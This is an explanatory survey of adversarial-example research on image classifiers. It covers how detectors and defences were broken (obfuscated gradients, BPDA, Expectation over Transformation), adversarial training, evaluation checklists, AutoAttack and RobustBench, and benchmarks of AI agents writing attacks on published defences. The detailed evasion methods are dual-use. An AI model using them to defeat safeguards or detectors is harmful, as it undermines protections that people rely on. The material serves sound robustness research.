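By 2017 several groups had turned from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker, who differed in how much they knew about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data, while a perfect-knowledge attacker has both.

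Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which examined the inner layers of the network, had caught 99% of adversarial examples from older methods. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples from their attack and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

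Another detector relied on a quirk of the data, much as Mahoney and Chan's address detector had. It looked for unusual values in the components of an image that normally vary least. On MNIST, these components mostly describe the border, which is almost always pure black in real digits. Attacks tended to leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, natural and attacked images showed no detectable difference in these components.

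The perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together, so Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the classifier's scores for its $N$ classes, and let $d$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. They kept the $N$ scores as they were and added one more:

$$s_{N+1} = (1 + d)\,\max(s_1, \dots, s_N)$$

The extra class $N+1$ means "attacked". If the detector flags the image, the bracket exceeds 1 and the extra class gets the highest score (provided the classifier's top score is positive). If the detector doesn't flag it, an ordinary class does. An attacker can then run a standard attack on the combined scores, aiming for a wrong ordinary class. Any attack that succeeds also gets past the detector. Against a detector that had caught 98% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, this worked every time, and the average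 L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

A detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, was harder to beat. It ran each image through the network about 30 times and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier as before, it still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They traced the problem to their own objective, whose value varied too much for the search to balance it against the size of the change to the image. They replaced it with an average over several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

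A less persistent evaluator could have honestly reported that the dropout detector withstood most attacks by someone with full knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed changes about five times as large to get past it, though people still couldn't see them. It was the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken, and five of the others gave no extra protection at all.

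Keeping a detector's trained parameters secret helped little. In a test of one detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a separate copy, crafted images that fooled it, and used them against the defender's version with 98% success, the same rate as against a network with no detector.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

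Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, worked out how gradient masking happens and how an attacker can get around it. They called masking caused by a defence's own design "obfuscated gradients" and described three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They arise when a defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or when the numbers become unstable, as with distillation. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network at each use, so a gradient from one run may not be right for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations that multiply many slopes together. Halving the slope at each of 100 steps shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and doubling it at each step enlarges it by the same factor.

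Testers can notice that something is wrong without knowing which form they are facing:

- A single large step works better than many small ones, although the longer search should do at least as well.
- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access. A defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, showed this sign in its own paper. Its authors reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but images made on a different network brought it down to 67%.
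- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when it could replace the whole image. The authors of Defense-GAN, a defence that swaps each image for a similar one from an image generator, reported at most 30% success for such an attack.
- Random guessing within the limit finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A much looser limit does not make the attack more successful.

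None of these is a sure test, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case.

### A rounding step, worked through

A toy image has two pixels, with brightness $a = 0.62$ and $b = 0.36$. The defence rounds each value to one decimal place, and the classifier subtracts the rounded $b$ from the rounded $a$. It answers "cat" if the result is below 0.33 and "dog" otherwise. The rounded values are 0.6 and 0.4, and their difference is 0.2, so the classifier answers "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05.

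Moving $a$ from 0.62 to 0.63 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero, and the same is true for $b$. Projected gradient descent uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, and the sign of zero is zero, so the input doesn't change.

Rounding hardly changes the image, though, so the attacker can pretend that it does nothing when working out the slope. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier behind it, the approximation is

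$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

The classifier's score rises with $a$ and falls with $b$, so the attacker raises $a$ and lowers $b$. After a step of 0.02, the pixels are 0.64 and 0.34, which round to 0.6 and 0.3. The difference is now 0.3, so the answer is still "cat". After another step, they are 0.66 and 0.32, which round to 0.7 and 0.3. The difference is 0.4 and the answer is "dog". Each pixel has moved by 0.04, which is within the limit. Without rounding, the difference would be 0.34, which is also enough to change the answer, so the rounding did not protect against these two steps.

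An attacker could try every combination of up and down for two pixels, but 3,072 numbers have $2^{3072}$ combinations, so even a rough estimate of the slope is extremely useful.

Athalye and colleagues called this remedy Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A computer calculates a network's answer in a forward pass and then its slopes in a backward pass, and the attacker replaces the awkward step only in the backward pass. If the step changes the image a lot, the attacker uses a smooth function that resembles it, such as a ramp in place of a staircase. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker against thermometer encoding and failed against another defence, PixelDefend.

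For random defences the remedy is to average. If $t$ is a random alteration of the image, then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla f(t(x))$$

The gradient of the average score equals the average of the individual gradients, so the attacker can draw several random alterations, compute a gradient for each, and step in the average direction. That step tends to work whichever alteration comes next. This method, called Expectation over Transformation, needed only ten draws per step against a defence that randomly switched off neurons.

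Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over random resizings and paddings, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

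### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof, and kept to each paper's threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

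| Defence | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
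| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The rows do not rank the defences, because the limits on the attacker differ and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder than MNIST. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an image's distances to its neighbours, was also not intended as a defence.

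Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They searched the images its generator could produce and found some that looked like the original digit but got the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged and misclassified them all. The real version matched images to the generator's output imprecisely, which altered them and spoiled the attack. A second attack, which approximated the matching step, succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's success in some of the other 55% of cases may therefore owe more to imprecise matching than to a sound idea.

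All nine papers considered adaptive attacks and argued that their defences resisted them, but in several the adaptive testing was done badly. It is easier to make a rule requiring such tests than one ensuring they are done well. The evaluation checklists that appeared from 2019 were partly a response to this problem.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues had put this idea in the form of a single optimisation problem:

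$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer part is training, which makes that worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss were tiny for an image, no allowed change could fool the network on it. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the method's success depends on how close the attack comes to it.

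A network trained on a weak attack can learn to exploit a flaw in the attack instead of learning to recognise the attacked images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. It scored 76.6% on clean images and between 86% and 89% on attacked ones. The method uses the correct label to compute its change, and the network had learned to infer the label from the pattern of the noise, which Kurakin and his colleagues called label leaking.

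Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues described a subtler failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training against a one-step attack can make a network hard to fool, or it can distort the network's loss near each image so that a single step fails to find an effective attack. One-step attacks on the trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily, which suggested the second outcome. Training had produced gradient masking that nobody designed, because the masking lowered the measured loss.

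Another problem with precomputed attacks is that they exploit an earlier network's errors. As training moves the decision boundary, the old images stop fooling the network and new errors appear elsewhere. The cascade defence in the table added adversarial examples from a first network to the training data for a second, and otherwise used one-step attacks. It kept 15% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.015 (about four brightness steps), compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

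Their method runs projected gradient descent inside the training loop. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the program attacks the current network from a random starting point, taking seven steps of size 2 and changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. It then updates the network on the attacked images. Each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that stays at least a fixed distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained this way put every image in the same class.

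Thermometer encoding also used a multi-step attack inside the training loop, but the encoding weakened that attack. The trained network appeared to have 80% robust accuracy, but under the attack from Athalye and colleagues it had 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Attacking the current network during training is therefore not enough if the attack is weak.

The defence that survived had modest results. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. They called this "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, accuracy was 89.3% under their strongest attack.

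A better attack could still lower these figures. Athalye and colleagues could not push the CIFAR-10 figure below the claimed value, and they noted that the paper already included checks for the warning signs of gradient masking. This makes the figure much more believable than the others in the table but does not prove it.

The protection also applies only to the changes used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the change exceeded the limit of 0.3. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on L-infinity changes alone gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and that other researchers had found the method hard to scale to ImageNet. More recently, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary projected gradient descent on publicly available image models and found that the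 altered pictures also fooled commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

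## Checklists, adaptive attacks and standard attack suites, from 2019

Most defences published before 2019 failed once someone else tested them, and the original tests tended to contain the same few mistakes. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for catching these mistakes. They included a check only if they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw.

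The checklists' main requirements are a stated threat model and an adaptive attack. Most of the other items help a tester check whether the attack was working at all.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and can do | A claim too vague to refute |
| Attack the complete defence, with a loss adapted to it | An attack that fails only because nobody adjusted it |
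| Report accuracy on clean inputs, and how many of them the defence rejects | A defence that resists attacks by being useless |
| Double the number of steps | A search that stopped too early |
| Raise the limit until every attack succeeds | A faulty attack |
| Try attacks that use no gradients | Gradient masking |
| Fix the random choices of a randomised defence, then attack | An attack that fails for some reason other than the randomness |
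| Test with attacks that played no part in training | A model that has learned to resist one attack only |
| Try a new attack on a defence known to be broken | An attack that would not work on anything |
| Release the code and the trained model | Mistakes that the defenders overlooked |

Testers can check an attack without knowing anything about the defence by raising the limit on how much the attack may change each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a paper reports higher accuracy at that limit, its attack must be faulty.

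The number of steps is harder to judge. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to test with only a few, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Releasing code matters because checking other people's defences takes a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that retested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

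They also discourage tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors solely to show that some detectors failed even against it. They regret not having made this clear, and ask others not to cite the study to justify such tests.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known, does not satisfy them all.

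### Thirteen defences retested

Researchers quickly adopted adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were tested with them in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and weakened every one, in most cases reducing its accuracy to that of a comparable undefended model.

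"Nearly all" slightly overstates the proportion in their own sample, since by their account three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive analysis. The sample isn't random, because they looked for defences that illustrated different ideas. But they reported the results for every defence they initially selected, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

None of this required new techniques. The original testers had the right tools but often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without asking how the new one differed. Tramèr and colleagues' general advice is to keep an attack as simple as possible, because each extra part is another place for a mistake. Under that heading they describe six themes:

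- Attack the whole defence at once. A defence called EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, which gave them a smooth stand-in for the vote, and ordinary projected gradient descent then left 1.5% accuracy. The original paper had reported 13.5% at a limit about three times as large.
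- Find the parts that matter. One classifier combined four terms into a score for each class, and its designers' attack tried to optimise everything together. Only one of the terms had much influence. An attack that concentrated on it, and also evaded a detector at the end, left 1% accuracy.
- Choose an objective that makes the search easy. It can be simpler to aim for one particular wrong class, or to imitate the network's internal response to a real image of that class, than to push an image away from the right answer.
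- Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
- Try other search methods and settings. The designers of one group of networks had attacked it with ten small steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. A different attack removed the rest.
- Use a strong attack in adversarial training. A defence called ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again. With adversarial training added, it was less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the attack used in training was too weak.

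### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All does so by design. In an ordinary network, a unit passes on its value if it is positive. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, each layer passes on only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the version that did best in the original tests, $k$ is a tenth of the number of units in the layer.

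Suppose $k$ is 1 and the two largest values in a layer are 0.50 and 0.49. A change to the image that raises the second value by 0.02 switches the first unit off and the second one on, so the next layer receives a quite different input. The loss near any image therefore consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on, not the jump at its edge.

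Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The designers had also tried an attack that used images made for a separately trained copy of the network, so it didn't need the network's own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues consider that a weak test, since even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time.

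They solved this by measuring the slope over a whole neighbourhood. At each step they sampled 20,000 random points around the image, in pairs on opposite sides, and estimated which direction raised the loss on average. The random changes had a standard deviation of 8/255, the same as the attacker's limit, so they extended across many plateaus. After 100 steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

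The attack needs a lot of computation, about two million samples per image, but an attacker who knows the network can run it. Adversarial training without k-Winners-Take-All keeps accuracy under attack far above 0.16%, so adding the defence made the network less robust.

### When a higher loss means a worse attack

Even a perfect search fails if it maximises the wrong thing. The clearest case among the thirteen is a detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and checks how the network's scores change. Let $z_y$ be the score of the class the network chose and $z_i$ the score of some other class. The detector computes

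$$\big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the noise. This is the chosen class's lead before the noise minus its average lead afterwards. If the lead shrinks too much for any other class $i$, the detector rejects the image.

A real image might have a lead of 8 that noise lowers to 7, a drop of 1. Projected gradient descent makes the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so its image might have a lead of 40 that noise lowers to 25, a drop of 15. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, where the lead might be 0.1 and noise could lower it to −6, a drop of 6.1. The detector rejects both attack images, and running projected gradient descent for longer only makes its image easier to detect.

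(The numbers are invented, but Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern.)

An attacker needs an image about as confident, and about as resistant to noise, as a real one. Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ with nearly the same scores, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The original paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% of the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, and none after they averaged over the noise during the search. The detector's designers had already tried averaging over the noise, but they used the usual loss function, and their attack rarely succeeded.

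Another of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class, and an image only had to pass the detector for the class the network assigned to it. The designers tried to fool all the detectors together, so most of their attack was directed at detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues ran one attack for each wrong class, aimed at the network and that class's detector, and kept the best result. This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

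### Graph networks

Researchers who defended other kinds of models often had not yet begun to test adaptively. Graph neural networks classify items partly by their links to other items, for example predicting a paper's subject partly from the papers it cites. An attacker adds or removes links to change the classification. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Researchers usually attacked an undefended network and then gave the same altered graph to the defended one.

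They sorted the defences by method and chose seven, usually the most cited of their kind, before running any experiments. When a defence did badly with its published settings, they looked for better ones. They measured robustness with a summary over attacks of many sizes. By that measure, the defences were still about 40% less robust on average under adaptive attacks than under the usual test. Almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended network.

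SVD-GCN did worst. It replaces the table of links with a simplified approximation, which removes most of the links that an ordinary attack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible link would survive this step and favoured those that would survive best. On one citation network, changing 5% of the links left SVD-GCN with 9% accuracy, while the undefended network stayed above 70%. They took about three days to get a first version of this attack working, compared with half an hour for an attack on another defence.

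They also published their altered graphs so that others could run a quick test on new defences. They call this test a bare minimum. Even SVD-GCN would have partly passed if someone had invented it later and tried it on the graphs made for the other six defences.

The main results come from two small datasets, and two of the defences kept some of their advantage in some settings. The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much the usual test overstated robustness, and it may not hold for other graphs.

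### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get badly wrong results, because they had to tune the attack by hand for each defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model.

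Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. Each starts with large steps and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

The two versions use different losses. One uses the standard loss, which can lose its gradient when a network's scores are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The other divides by a difference between scores. With the scores in descending order as $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$, the basic form for an image that the network still classifies correctly is

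$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. A defence can't hide the slope of this loss by making all its scores larger. (AutoAttack runs a variant that aims at particular wrong classes.)

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that move the classifier closer to a mistake. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

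AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. This can give a lower accuracy than reporting the result of the single strongest attack. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, so accuracy under A is 60%. Attack B fools it on images 3 to 7, so accuracy under B is 50%. An attacker who tries both on every image succeeds on images 1 to 7, which reduces accuracy to 30%.

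In general, let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if not. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i)$$

The left side is the figure to report, though it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The full suite often lowers accuracy only slightly more than its strongest attack does alone. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, the two most effective attacks reduced accuracy to 20.44% and 32.34%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50%. The designers had reported an accuracy of 52.4% under attack.

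Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models without random parts. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and that model's designers had used an attack that needed much more computation. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues again held up well, with 44.04% accuracy under the suite.

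### RobustBench

Scoring every defence with the same suite made it possible to rank them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, and ran AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. By 2021 it had more than 120 entries. The leader on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 classified 92.23% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under the strongest known attack was 66.56%, over 20 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues. The top entries still used versions of adversarial training, improved with extra data and other changes.

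To keep the scores reliable, the organisers excluded defences whose gradients are generally zero, defences with random parts, and defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They had found that such designs often just mask gradients. These rules would have excluded several of the ICLR 2018 defences. The ranking therefore covers only defences that a standard attack can test fairly well, and the organisers accept that this may bias it.

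They also added a warning for the cases that remain. Square Attack should find few errors that the gradient attacks missed, so the leaderboard marks a score as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. They introduced the rule because of k-Winners-Take-All, where the further drop was over 10 points. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered that network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Anyone can submit a better attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found so far alongside AutoAttack's figure.

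Some researchers object that the standard test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) contains evidence that, when each pixel can change by up to 8/255, simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, so few attacks would succeed in practice. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they tested by designing attacks that did.

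AutoAttack can identify a robust model, but its harshness is a bigger drawback for anyone comparing ordinary models, because most of them score too low to rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

### The same attack in two libraries

A tester who downloads an attack also relies on the quality of its code. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations. Only a few consistently outperformed the rest, and programming errors kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

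In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) rank attacks by running each one on nine networks with the same budget, counting every calculation of the network's output or gradient. For each attack on a network, they plot the network's accuracy against the size of the change to the input. They then draw a combined curve showing the lowest accuracy any of the attacks reached at each size. An attack whose curve matches the combined curve scores 1, and the score falls as the area between the two curves grows. The attack's final score is its average over the networks.

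The self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent from AutoAttack is among the best attacks in the ranking. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART, another library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who used the weaker implementation would overestimate a network's robustness, and readers could not detect the error if the tester's paper gave only the attack's name.

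A high score means an attack comes close to the best of those tested. If all the tested attacks miss the same errors, one of them can still score 1.

### Can a program replace the expert?

Better tools had not solved the problem by 2025. Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that poor evaluations had often held it back. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how much of the testing a program can do.

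Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They said that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A standard suite such as AutoAttack is also public, so defenders can keep changing a design until the suite fails to break it. The resulting defence may be sound, or it may just happen to stop AutoAttack's four attacks. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences, including those that detect and reject attacked images.

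Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as the developers of AutoAttack. In two cases, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attack broke the defence completely. One of these defences, K-Winners-Take-All, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the tailored attack, although the two teams may not have tested exactly the same network.

Croce and Hein could reply that most defences never get such expert attention. Without any tuning, their AutoAttack suite had found lower accuracy than the defenders' own tests in 48 of 49 cases. On this evidence, AutoAttack tests a defence better than the typical defender does, but not as well as a determined specialist.

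Both sides agree that passing a standard suite is not enough. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, and the RobustBench organisers ask for outside adaptive attacks because they too worry that defenders will adapt to the suite. Tramèr and colleagues accept tests with existing attacks as a sanity check, but would put the results in an appendix. The two sides disagree about which figure a reader should look at first. A suite gives comparable figures, which a field needs to learn which ideas work. An attack tailored to one defence is much better evidence for someone who wants to rely on that defence.

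### AI agents as attackers

The specialist's work was always partly automated. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defences was for a person to write code and run it. Language models can now write code too, so an AI agent might be able to produce a new attack for each defence.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can break published defences, using 51 implementations. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and has to return altered versions. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these falls below half of its accuracy on clean images. For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

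An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, then made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack work on 11. Where a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix, and human testers had often gone wrong at the same point. Other failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

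Later agents did better. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported new scores in July 2025, in the conference version of the paper.

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published defences. Testing only on the exercises, with their tidy code, would have hidden most of this difference.

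These percentages need some care, because some of the defences already had published attacks that a model might have encountered in training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. A perfect attacker might also score below 100%, because some defences partly work. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.14% on clean images, would narrowly count as unbroken. The scores are also more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better.

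Tramèr and colleagues argued that someone can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. This argument applies to a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, but not to an agent that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it. If agents learn to repair misleading gradients reliably, defenders could run a tailored attack before publication for a few dollars. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

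## Testing against attacks the defender did not foresee, from 2018

An attack tailored to a particular defence usually still stays within the defender's threat model, which for images has mostly meant a limit on the size of the change. By 2018, more than fifty recent papers had proposed defences against small changes to a randomly chosen image, mostly citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case.

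They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item with changes nobody can see | None found |
| A given item with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguised face, with guards watching |
| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face |

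Someone streaming a pirated broadcast has to get past software that recognises it, but his viewers want him to succeed and will accept a cropped picture. A spammer writes his message from scratch, so he has no original to stay close to.

Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind sometimes knocks signs down too, so a car has to cope with missing signs however well its classifier works.

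They also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on that dataset. They changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, which left the digit readable to a person but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack drew a straight line at a random angle across the image. It needed no access to the network's parameters and typically found an error within about six tries.

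### Birds, bicycles and a 90-day prize

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an image. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which networks could already do perfectly on ordinary photographs. A defender submits a program that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers get the code and trained parameters, and may submit any picture. The defence is broken if the program answers "bicycle" for a picture that all the human judges agree plainly shows a bird.

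One such picture was enough to break a defence. A defence that always declined to answer would never make a mistake, so the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

This kind of test takes a lot of work from human judges. If an attack can change a photograph's pixels only slightly, a computer can score it by itself, because a picture very close to a photograph of a bird still shows a bird. Without that limit, somebody has to look at every picture, so the proposal allowed each team only ten attacks a day.

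Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks. They expected many defences to pass only because their designers had, intentionally or not, fitted them to those three attacks. A later competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also allowed large and visible changes, but it aimed to find stronger attacks.

### What phishers and spammers do

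Gilmer and colleagues relied mainly on plausible scenarios, whereas *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks on systems in use. One of these systems was a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages partly by their appearance, such as their logos. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which were passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector.

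The phishers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped something in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how a given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that made the detector confidently wrong, as a good gradient attack might, would not have reached the analysts. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but not that gradient attacks are rare.

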